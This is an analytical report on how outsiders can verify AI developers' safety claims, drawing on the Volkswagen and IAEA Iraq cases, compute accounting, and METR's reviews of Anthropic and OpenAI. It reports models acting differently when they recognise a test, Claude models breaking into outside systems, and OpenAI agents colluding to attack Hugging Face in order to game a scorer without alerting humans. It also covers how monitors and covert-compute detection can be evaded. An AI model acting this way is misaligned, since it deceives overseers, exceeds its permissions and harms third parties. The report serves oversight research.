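Apollo Research argues that evaluators should now assume evaluation awareness always affects black-box tests, and that they therefore need to see and alter what happens inside a model. Apollo wants them to have the model's full written reasoning, its internal activity, the ability to retrain it, and versions with fewer safeguards. If a developer has a way to suppress evaluation awareness in its own tests, Apollo wants outside evaluators to get it too. It also says they should have whatever access the developer's own testers had, unless the developer can show that the evaluators do not need it.

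Tlaie and Farrell (2025) made a similar case a year earlier in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, comparing black-box testing to biology without a microscope. Some of the tools they describe could let evaluators search a model's internal activity for patterns associated with a particular concept. Others could let them strengthen or weaken such a pattern while the model is running and see how its behavior changes.

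AI testers can weaken the internal patterns linked to a model's awareness that it is being evaluated, which is the closest they can come to making a car in a laboratory run as if it were on the road. When Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehavior increased. A tester could not have discovered this by talking to the models.

The tools have serious limits, however. A search for one pattern can miss a model that represents the same idea in another way, so finding nothing is again weak evidence. Researchers also can't easily estimate the rate of false alarms, because they have no independent record of when a model has recognized a test. Weakening a pattern may also disturb other parts of the model's reasoning, so some of the extra misbehavior may be a side effect. Tlaie and Farrell note that even developers have limited insight into how their models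 work, so full access would not give an outsider a full explanation.

White-box access also puts the developer at risk of having its model stolen. Tlaie and Farrell preferred evaluations on the developer's premises but considered them infeasible in 2025. Apollo suggests isolated environments for the most sensitive work.

Apollo tests models for deception, so it has an interest in this argument. The published measurements do not show that awareness distorts every black-box test, and nobody needed to look inside GPT-6.2 Astra to learn that it could break into Zero Energy. The argument is much stronger for claims that a model is honest or would not undermine its developer, because a deceptive model that recognized the test could produce the same results as an honest one.

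### Where the comparison with Volkswagen breaks down

Volkswagen intended to deceive regulators. Its engineers wrote software to recognize the test, which left code that investigators could find and employees who could confess. An AI developer's engineers may write no such code. Apollo attributes evaluation awareness to the general reasoning skills that models acquire in training, which help them work out what situation they are in. The developer might report its test results honestly without knowing that the model behaves differently outside the tests.

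Some of the remedies that worked on Volkswagen would therefore work less well on AI. If nobody at the company had noticed the problem, there would be no lie to prosecute, and interviews with staff and searches of internal messages would find nothing. But an honest developer has good reason to help outsiders look, whereas Volkswagen tried to explain the evidence away.

A developer might also produce a deceptive model through carelessness. Suppose its staff repeatedly run a set of safety tests, retrain the model whenever it misbehaves, and stop when it passes. They may have taught the model to behave well everywhere, or only in situations that resemble the tests. If they also train it not to mention being tested, they remove the clearest warning sign without fixing the problem. Nobody intends to deceive a regulator, but the results would look as clean as the Jetta's did in the laboratory. An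 inspector could check for this by asking which tests the developer used during training, then testing the model in different situations.

The best check on Volkswagen was to measure its cars in ordinary use, and records of a model's real work could provide a similar check for AI. A model is less likely to treat a real task as a test, though it still may. But the developer holds most of those records, and all of them if only its own staff use the model.

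## Iraq before 1991 and the limits of declared sites

An inspector who relies on a developer's records may not see all of them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, had this problem in Iraq. In the 1980s, its inspectors regularly visited a research center where Iraq was secretly working on a nuclear weapon, and they accounted for all the material Iraq had declared.

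### The part of Tuwaitha that nobody inspected

Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the IAEA check their nuclear material. Inspectors visited the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre, near Baghdad, twice a year to check two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. According to Thorne's *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992), these facilities took up little more than a quarter of the site. In remarks quoted by the Washington Institute, Demetrius Perricos, who led the first inspection after the 1991 Gulf War, recalled that Iraq had done most of its secret development work in an area of Tuwaitha that the inspectors had never entered.

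The inspectors did what governments had asked of them. In *Timeline Iraq* (Baute, 2004), the head of the IAEA's Iraq office explains that governments had assumed treaty members would keep their promises, so the agency only had to verify what each country declared. According to Hansard (1990), the record of the British Parliament, the IAEA announced on November 27, 1990, while Iraq was occupying Kuwait, that it could account for all the material under its supervision. This seems to have been accurate, since inspectors who returned after the war quickly located most of the material, some of which Iraq had buried in farmland to protect it from bombing.

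Other governments suspected Iraq of running a covert program. A British minister told Parliament that Britain had voiced concern about it several times, and that the IAEA could request a special inspection if it had reason to suspect a diversion to military use (Hansard, 1991). But the agency had little evidence of its own, because national intelligence services held most of what was known.

### How the program came to light

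After the war, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare everything and gave the IAEA far wider powers. Iraq's declaration of April 27, 1991 listed 23 buildings at Tuwaitha. It left out a uranium enrichment plant at Tarmiya and a weapons center at Al Atheer, according to an IAEA text reproduced by FAS, an American research group.

Inspectors arrived in May. At Tuwaitha they found stripped buildings, burned records and debris that someone had apparently scattered to cover traces of earlier work. Iraq had said that Tarmiya made electrical transformers, but the inspectors noticed that its electricity supply was far too large for that. American experts who had enriched uranium with giant magnets during the Second World War then studied photographs of the buildings. Meanwhile, aerial photographs taken just after the inspectors left showed Iraqis near Tuwaitha digging up large discs, which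 were magnets for enriching uranium.

The second team tried to find them, but guards at a military camp kept the inspectors out for three days, and by then the equipment was gone. A few days later the team arrived at a camp unannounced. While guards argued at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Their colleagues chased it and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles loaded with equipment. In July, under threat of tougher sanctions, Iraq admitted to three enrichment methods and nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported.

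More careful measurement of the declared fuel would have revealed almost none of this. The IAEA now distinguishes between the correctness and the completeness of a declaration. According to IAEA training slides, checking correctness gives assurance that a country has not diverted its declared material, while checking completeness gives assurance that it has no undeclared material. If a country declares 100 containers of uranium, an inspector who weighs all 100 learns a lot about whether the declaration is correct but nothing about whether the country has other containers.

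### The 1997 Additional Protocol

In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which countries can add to their existing safeguards agreements. It requires them to describe all their nuclear fuel activities, including those that involve no nuclear material, and to give inspectors much wider access. According to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, inspectors can ask to visit any location with 24 hours' notice, and some inspections at declared facilities require only two hours' notice. Baute thinks that with such powers the IAEA would have prevented most of the secret work at Tuwaitha.

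Inspectors also take environmental samples by wiping surfaces with a cloth, as Wagman describes in *Life cycle of a sample*. A laboratory then checks the samples for particles of nuclear material, which can remain after a country has removed the equipment. Stripping a building is therefore much less likely to fool an inspector than it was in 1991.

The agency compares what it finds with satellite images, public documents and information from other governments. Intelligence mainly helps it decide where to look. Baute warns that defectors can invent stories that nobody can check, and that in Iraq satellite images were far from enough to show whether nuclear work was going on.

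The best evidence that inspectors can check whether a declaration is complete also comes from Iraq. In March 2003, after 247 inspections at 147 sites, the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program, although it wanted more time. The United States and its allies then invaded, and the American-led search found nothing to contradict the agency. But the inspectors had worked under a Security Council mandate that went well beyond the Additional Protocol. They had also spent years learning how the old program worked, helped by documents that Iraq handed over after a senior official defected in 1995.

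Results under the Protocol itself are more modest. At the end of 2024, 137 countries had both the Protocol and a full inspection agreement in force. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of them, but for 61 others it could conclude this only about declared material. Even the stronger conclusion means that a broad search found no sign of hidden work, which does not prove that none exists.

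Inspectors still depend on the cooperation of the country they are inspecting. A government can decline to adopt the Protocol, and one that has adopted it can ask for "managed access", which limits what inspectors see to protect secrets. If a government refuses access, the IAEA can report the refusal but cannot compel entry. In November 2025 its director general reported that inspectors had returned to Iran and visited many of the facilities that June's military attacks had not damaged, but that full inspections had not resumed (IAEA, 2025). He has also said that the agency cannot give assurance that Iran's program is peaceful unless Iran helps resolve the outstanding questions.

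### What an AI developer could leave out

A frontier AI developer could describe one training run accurately and omit another. It could leave out a model that only its staff use, or run a safety test on ten checkpoints and report only the one that did best. Records can also have gaps, as METR and Redwood found in their investigation at OpenAI. Pledges to slow AI development raise the same problem, because a company that promises not to start a large training run is making a claim about all its computers.

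Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report of July 2025, consider how rival countries could check each other's compliance with an AI treaty. They point out that absence is harder to prove than presence, as it is in tests of a model's abilities. But training a large model requires specialized chips, and there are only so many of those. The more of their use an inspector can account for, the less remains for anything undeclared:

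$$\text{undeclared computing} \le \text{total computing} - \text{verified computing}$$

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) calculates a developer's total operations by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the time they were active and their utilization (the share of peak speed they reached). Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips for 30 days, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, at 40% utilization. The total is about 10²⁶ operations. If inspectors verify 90% of it, about 10²⁵ operations remain unexplained. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists four proposed treaties that would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The unexplained operations would be ten times the lowest of these limits, so they could include a serious violation.

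The calculation also fails if the developer supplies the utilization figure. A company whose chips ran at 40% could report 30% and hide a quarter of its work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests looking for signs of this, such as declared work that seems unnecessarily slow or chips that draw more power than the declared work should need.

A developer could hide a training run in a data center that inspectors don't know about, as Iraq hid nuclear work at Tarmiya, or in one they visit, as Iraq did at Tuwaitha.

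### Finding undeclared data centers

Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of an estimated 20.2 million AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. But Epoch had matched only 15% of the chips to particular facilities, because it concentrated on the largest ones. Harack and colleagues propose a registry that would give every chip an identity and record its owner.

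Satellites can spot the cooling equipment of data centers that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. In one small trial, an automated classifier found every data center above that size and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same type of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out a secret facility with as many as 100,000 chips if its owner were actively hiding it, though this would be difficult.

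Electricity records can also reveal an undisclosed data center, much as the power supply revealed Tarmiya. But paper mills, smelters and cryptocurrency mines draw large, steady loads too, so the records are mostly useful for choosing which buildings to inspect.

A national regulator would have an easier job than a treaty inspector in a rival country. It could legally require chip sellers, cloud companies and electricity suppliers to produce their records, and a developer would struggle to keep a false account consistent with all of them. So hidden data centers are probably a smaller worry for domestic regulation than hidden work in known ones.

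### Finding undeclared work in known data centers

During training, chips alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, and their power use rises and falls with this cycle. Chips that answer users' questions have no such regular cycle. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a power meter on a data center that was supposed to be serving users only. Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms 1% of the time. The best disguise they tried hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a whole day the method still caught at least 87% of these runs. In small experiments, that disguise also made training use roughly two to four times as much computing to reach the same result.

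Nobody has shown that this works in a real data center, and other machines with a similar rhythm would also set it off. It would also be less useful at a frontier developer, which trains models all the time, because inspectors there would need to know whether the training they detected was what the developer had declared.

Measurements on real hardware exist for only one chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. They could tell training, ordinary model use and other computing apart with 97% accuracy. When they disguised training by mixing small updates into ordinary use, their detector caught it only 48% to 88% of the time, until they added a rule to detect the dip in power that each update causes. An inspector would need physical access to the chips to take these measurements.

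*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) acknowledges that power readings also cannot show whether the declared work took place. Inspectors could check this by rerunning part of a declared training run. Like the back-checks in Gujarat, this tests only the correctness of the declaration, but each confirmed run leaves less computing unexplained.

Cloud companies keep billing records and logs of which customer used which chips. These are useful because the developer did not make them. However, a developer could split a run between several providers, and one that owns its data centers has no outside provider. Researchers are working on records that would be harder to falsify. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a signed log in which each entry depends on the one before, so that nobody could alter a step later without being noticed. The log would not reveal a run that the developer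 never recorded. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record a fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a data center. It would not stop a secret run, but it would make it harder to take the results out of the data center unnoticed.

| Evidence | Omission it could expose | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and ownership records | undeclared data center | available, with gaps |
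| Satellite images and electricity records | large undeclared data center | available, but weak below about 10 megawatts |
| Cloud billing and usage logs | undeclared run on rented chips | records exist; systematic audits are a proposal |
| Power meter outside the developer's control | undeclared training in a known data center | simulations and tests on one chip |
| Signed training logs and network recorders | altered records or secret transfers of results | research |
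| Meters built into chips | undeclared computing on those chips | research |

Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that nobody could yet verify whether data centers follow rules about what they compute, but that five years of serious effort could make it possible. They think separate monitoring devices could be ready after as little as several months of focused work. New features inside the chips would take years to spread, and inspectors have no way to examine an advanced chip fully without destroying it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that no published work yet shows how much a built-in monitor would slow a chip down.

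### Tests are easier to hide than training runs

Even perfect accounting of chips would probably miss a safety test with an unfavorable result, because the test would take so little computing. Suppose a model uses a trillion parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word) and writes 10,000 tokens in answer to each of 1,000 test questions. At about two operations per parameter per token, the test takes 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or one five-millionth of the computing in the earlier example.

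Inspectors would have to look for such tests in automatic logs or ask the staff who ran them. Harack and colleagues doubt that interviews would be reliable when the stakes are high, because the inspected party could employ only loyal people or keep witnesses away. A regulator could require developers to register important tests before running them, which would make it harder to drop a bad result afterwards. The regulator would then need to search the logs for unregistered tests.

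## What reviewers learned from Anthropic's documents and from inside

An outsider checking an AI developer's records has to start with whatever the developer provides. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five rounds of reviews of Anthropic's safety claims, with access that ranged from a single document to eleven weeks of internal data and interviews. This is not a controlled comparison, because the claims differed between reviews, but the company and the evaluator stayed the same, which makes it easier to see what the extra access added.

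| Published | Subject | What METR could use |
|---|---|---|
| October 28, 2025 | risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | unredacted report, internal critique, sample data, checklist, calls with staff |
| March 12, 2026 | risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | unredacted report, draft internal critique, answers to more than two dozen questions |
| May 8, 2026 | risk that Opus 4.6 could automate research | public report, private supplement, material from the March review |
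| October 20, 2026 | risk from misaligned models | internal version of the report |
| November 5, 2026 | how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research | private report, eleven weeks of internal data, about 15 interviews |

### The first review

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, which it defined as models acting on their own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received the full text, an internal team's critique, and sample data from earlier tests. METR then asked about points the argument depended on, such as how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors and what it had done about a "deceptive AI persona" in early versions of a model. It also sent a checklist of assumptions for Anthropic to confirm.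 Anthropic answered in writing and in calls with staff, but METR could not publish the answers to the checklist.

METR agreed that the risk was low. It objected mostly to Anthropic's reasoning, which is what an outsider can test best from documents. For example, Anthropic argued that a scheming model would gain little by pretending to be less capable, because the company would then give it less important work. METR replied that the model might be waiting for a better opportunity. METR's main worry was that Opus 4 could pursue a harmful goal by something like instinct, without writing out any reasoning that the tests would detect.

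The review also improved the report. A draft of METR's review listed six significant and 17 minor objections. The published version listed three significant and nine minor ones, mostly because Anthropic had revised its text or answered METR's questions.

Anthropic redacted some details of its training methods from the public report and asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions, which METR considered reasonable. Two of the redacted details affected METR's conclusions: an estimate of how much Anthropic had scaled up training for Opus 4, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers that it had shared both with METR.

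METR relied heavily on what Anthropic told it. For example, it asked Anthropic whether any employees had blown the whistle about the report, but an employer trying to hide such complaints would be unlikely to disclose them. METR said at the time that its practices would not hold up if a developer tried to game the review. It could judge whether Anthropic's conclusion followed from the evidence, but almost all the new evidence came from Anthropic.

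### Problems that Anthropic disclosed privately

The next report made a similar argument about a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR again received the full text, including five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) concluded that publishing these passages would have had some downside for Anthropic and given the public little information, though Anthropic could have released part of one.

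Some of the most useful information came from Anthropic's answers to METR's questions. Anthropic had scanned the model's training environments for ones that rewarded behavior such as seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed to run on 4% of them, and that staff had checked these and found nothing more worrying than in the rest. After learning more about the scan and the check, METR downgraded its objection from significant to minor.

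Anthropic also admitted to flaws in a test of whether the model could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. The model's real performance was probably worse than the report stated. This made METR slightly less worried about the model and slightly more worried that other experiments contained errors nobody had caught.

Anthropic's report did not reveal either problem. METR learned of them because Anthropic was candid in answering questions. A less candid company could have answered the same questions without mentioning the problems.

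METR disagreed most strongly about evaluation awareness, which it thought might have weakened the results of Anthropic's alignment tests. It was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from such tests. It also found little evidence of an upper limit on the model's abilities, because Anthropic relied mainly on a small staff survey. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because the public had been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

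### A missing answer in a staff survey

A survey of 16 employees was also the main evidence for the claim in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The model did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work that they no longer revealed its limits, so the company asked staff whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

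Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed it could. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, explains how the company arrived at that result. Eleven people initially answered that this was unlikely. Anthropic contacted the five who had answered differently, and four then agreed that it was unlikely. The fifth never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted the missing response as a negative one, and told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different".

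One response could hardly have changed the conclusion, but the survey had worse problems. The lowest probability employees could choose was "<50%", so someone who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 1%. Anthropic told employees in the survey's opening line that it would use the survey to rule a higher risk level in or out, and in one table it asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see". Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, so nobody would have corrected anyone who misread the question and answered too low.

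METR could make these criticisms because Anthropic gave it the survey questions and told it about the missing response. But METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, so it had to rely on Anthropic's account of them. It had no reason to think that anyone had pressed the five employees to change their answers.

METR also objected to the argument itself. Anthropic had tried to show that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research, but AI could speed up progress dramatically without doing that, for instance by running all the experiments while people decided what to study. METR suggested that Anthropic look for earlier signs of acceleration, such as changes in how efficiently its training methods used computing power.

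METR judged the report's evidence inadequate but accepted that the risk was very low. Its own tests had found limits to the model's abilities, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of science. In both the March and May reviews, METR's confidence therefore depended partly on the model's public record, which a model used only by Anthropic's staff would not have. METR said that without outside evidence it would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information.

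A nondisclosure agreement let Anthropic redact sensitive information from the May review or veto its publication. Anthropic did neither, and METR could say throughout that a review was under way. METR published one review of the report as it had received it and another that took into account the corrections it expected, so readers could see what its criticism had changed.

The review took two months. By the time METR published it, Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, that the report did not cover.

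### An incident missing from the records

Anthropic could not tell METR about problems it had not found. In July 2026, the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff assembling transcripts for METR in August came across a set that the search had missed. That set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

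METR had therefore published two reviews of Opus 4.6 before Anthropic identified this break-in. METR would not have found it by reading the risk reports more carefully or by asking better questions of the staff who wrote them. Anthropic found it because someone had to collect the raw records for an outsider.

The company then searched 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding all four again provides some evidence about the search's detection rate, because a search that caught only half of such incidents would have had a one in 16 chance of doing so. But all four occurred in tests built by the same partner, with the same kind of misconfiguration, so the search might do worse on incidents of another type.

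### Two METR teams and one risk report

In autumn 2026, two METR teams reviewed different sections of Anthropic's August risk report with very different access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its feedback.

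Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims about misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend. It also describes how the company monitors the models its staff use and how it tested that monitoring. Jurkovic and colleagues could use the report to check whether the claims followed from the evidence, but they could not attack the monitoring or read the logs. Charnock and colleagues report that the embedded evaluator of March 2026 had found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring by attacking it.

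The other METR team had the private report, a large amount of internal data and access to staff.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From mid-August to late October, the second team worked inside Anthropic with the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff, according to the news site Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI helping with the research. If AI speeds up its own development, models' capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to control them.

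METR interviewed Anthropic staff about 15 times and examined data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the company's use of AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), whose title refers to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, quotes a fuller list from METR. That list includes measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment but used free access to Anthropic's models, mostly to analyze data. Critics doubt that any invited evaluator can be fully independent.

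METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press report, Chan and Huamani (2026) note METR's warning that messier work might not have sped up as much and mention disagreements within METR's team.

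### How METR estimated the acceleration

The published part of the estimate relies on an index called AECI. This is Anthropic's version of an index by Epoch AI, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how quickly the index had risen in two periods:

$$\text{acceleration} = \frac{\text{points gained per year since October 2025}}{\text{points gained per year from March 2024 to October 2025}}$$

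The result was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two.

The answer depends on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's alternative calculations gave figures from 1.1, or hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4. METR suggested two explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the index would understate the abilities of Anthropic's models.

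Scores from unreleased models strengthened the case for acceleration. Mowshowitz argues that they rule out an explanation the released models alone left open, that Anthropic had made one large jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. Adding the unreleased models raised the estimate only modestly, from the figure of about 1.7 that Anthropic had published with one of its Haiku models to 1.9.

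METR found it harder to decide how much of the acceleration came from AI. It confidently ruled out growth in the computing power used for training as the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80%, but called this figure substantially uncertain and thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. The estimate relies partly on eliminating other explanations, so it could be wrong if METR overlooked one. Internal data on computing power and headcount let METR test explanations that outsiders could only have speculated about.

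METR also looked for bottlenecks, such as limits on computing power or data, that might prevent further acceleration, and found none. It understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, but Chan and Huamani report that Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so the internal evidence seems to have changed their minds. This is a reason to take the result more seriously than if it had confirmed what they already believed.

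### The public and private versions of the August report

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). The private version of this claim was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares both versions with METR's interpretation.

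| Source | How much AI had sped up Anthropic's research |
|---|---|
| Public report | significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Private report | central estimate just below 2, more likely too high than too low, but "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |
| METR | one of Anthropic's main indicators implied 1.97, so "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two" |

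Anthropic could fairly reply that the public sentence matched its best estimate, which it thought was probably too high. But if the best estimate is just under two, even moderate uncertainty leaves a good chance that the true figure is above two. The public could not tell whether the estimate was 1.3 or 1.97.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe. But it thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. It also said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

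METR calculated the 1.97 from figures in the private report, so an evaluator with access only to that document could have found much of the gap between the two versions. The weeks inside Anthropic were more important for checking whether the private estimate was right.

METR estimated that progress had doubled, but its published figures do not show whether AI had doubled the speed of Anthropic's research. METR compared the current pace with an earlier one, while Anthropic compared it with what the pace would be without AI. Suppose that Anthropic's models used to improve by one unit a year and now improve by two. If AI is responsible for 80% of the extra unit, the models would have improved by 1.2 units without it, so AI increased the pace by a factor of 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. If the models now improve by 1.3 units a year, the factor is about 1.2, and if they improve by 3, it is about 2.1.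 The true factor would be somewhat higher in each case, because AI already helped a little in the earlier period.

Some people at METR were less cautious about the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, quoted by Mowshowitz, thought Anthropic had apparently already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. On November 10, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on observations of current ones. The filing came five days after METR's reports, but the timing alone does not show that the reports prompted the decision.

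### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's November reports, but METR was allowed to say whether Anthropic had done so and whether its own findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR said it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz notes that the removed evidence included the analysis of bottlenecks.

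Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a plausible safety reason, because publishing any methods Anthropic has found for making AI better at AI research could speed up the process that METR was investigating. But the same information is commercially valuable, and a reader cannot tell how much each motive influenced a particular redaction.

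Much less was redacted from METR's earlier work. When it assessed four companies in early 2026, METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. The difference is probably due largely to the subject. Evidence about why a company's research is accelerating also shows how to accelerate research, so an evaluator who gets better evidence on this question can usually publish less of it.

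Readers can still check part of the argument by comparing the scores of Anthropic's released models over time, and by using METR's alternative calculations to see how much the result depends on METR's choices. METR also provided a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, although it said that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. The models that Anthropic releases in 2027 will offer a further test, because they should continue the steeper trend if the pace has doubled and stays there.

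Readers cannot check why METR favored a figure near two over 1.4, or why it saw no bottlenecks ahead. Publishing everything might not have settled these questions. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about how to combine it.

The public has to decide how far to trust METR on those parts. One reason to trust it is that it published a criticism of Anthropic's August report that the company would presumably have preferred to avoid. The estimate of rapid progress is weaker evidence of METR's independence, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and some investors would have welcomed the estimate.

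Charnock and colleagues recommend giving companies a narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information, while the evaluator keeps editorial control so that a company cannot remove a finding merely because it is unfavorable. Anthropic's right to redact was much broader, since nearly everything an evaluator learns inside a company is non-public. But METR's statement of the November terms does not mention the general veto that Anthropic had held over the May and October 20 reviews. METR had said in May that it wanted to end that veto.

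A second evaluator could read the unredacted evidence in confidence and say whether it supports METR's conclusions, much as engineers in Gujarat checked the auditors' readings. Anthropic would have to agree to this. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, but he thinks Congress should subpoena the company and read the full version.

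## The six-day investigation at OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, outside evaluators at OpenAI had to reconstruct an incident while the company was still working out what had happened, whereas at Anthropic, METR mostly checked arguments that the company had already written down.

In early July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of test problems in which an agent has to break into software through one specified weakness. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but on July 8 some of them began leaving each other messages, and between July 11 and 13 hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI did not notice. After Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On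 July 20 OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly the next day.

### Terms of the investigation

OpenAI asked METR to examine how the agents had behaved. Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at the company over three visits. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), sets out the terms they had accepted.

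OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine, June 26 to July 13. The agreement also limited them to seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the benchmark had contributed. METR had already published close equivalents of the first six in a post on how to investigate such incidents, and OpenAI asked for the seventh.

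The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free. They could describe the general scope and terms of their work, and OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report noted it. METR could not say the same about its November report on Anthropic, although Anthropic had a similar right to redact. The most visible restriction at OpenAI was a limit of 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The private version had over 100, so the public version paraphrases many of them.

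### What the agents did

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Once the attack was under way, nearly every agent on the board took part, even though many wrote in their reasoning that it was outside their task. One agent called the attack malicious and did not join. A search of the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried to do so.

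The investigation also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI had publicly said that they wanted to steal solutions to the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. But within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any of the problems. Many of them had problems that could not be solved in the required way, and they expected the scorer to reject answers they had obtained improperly. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

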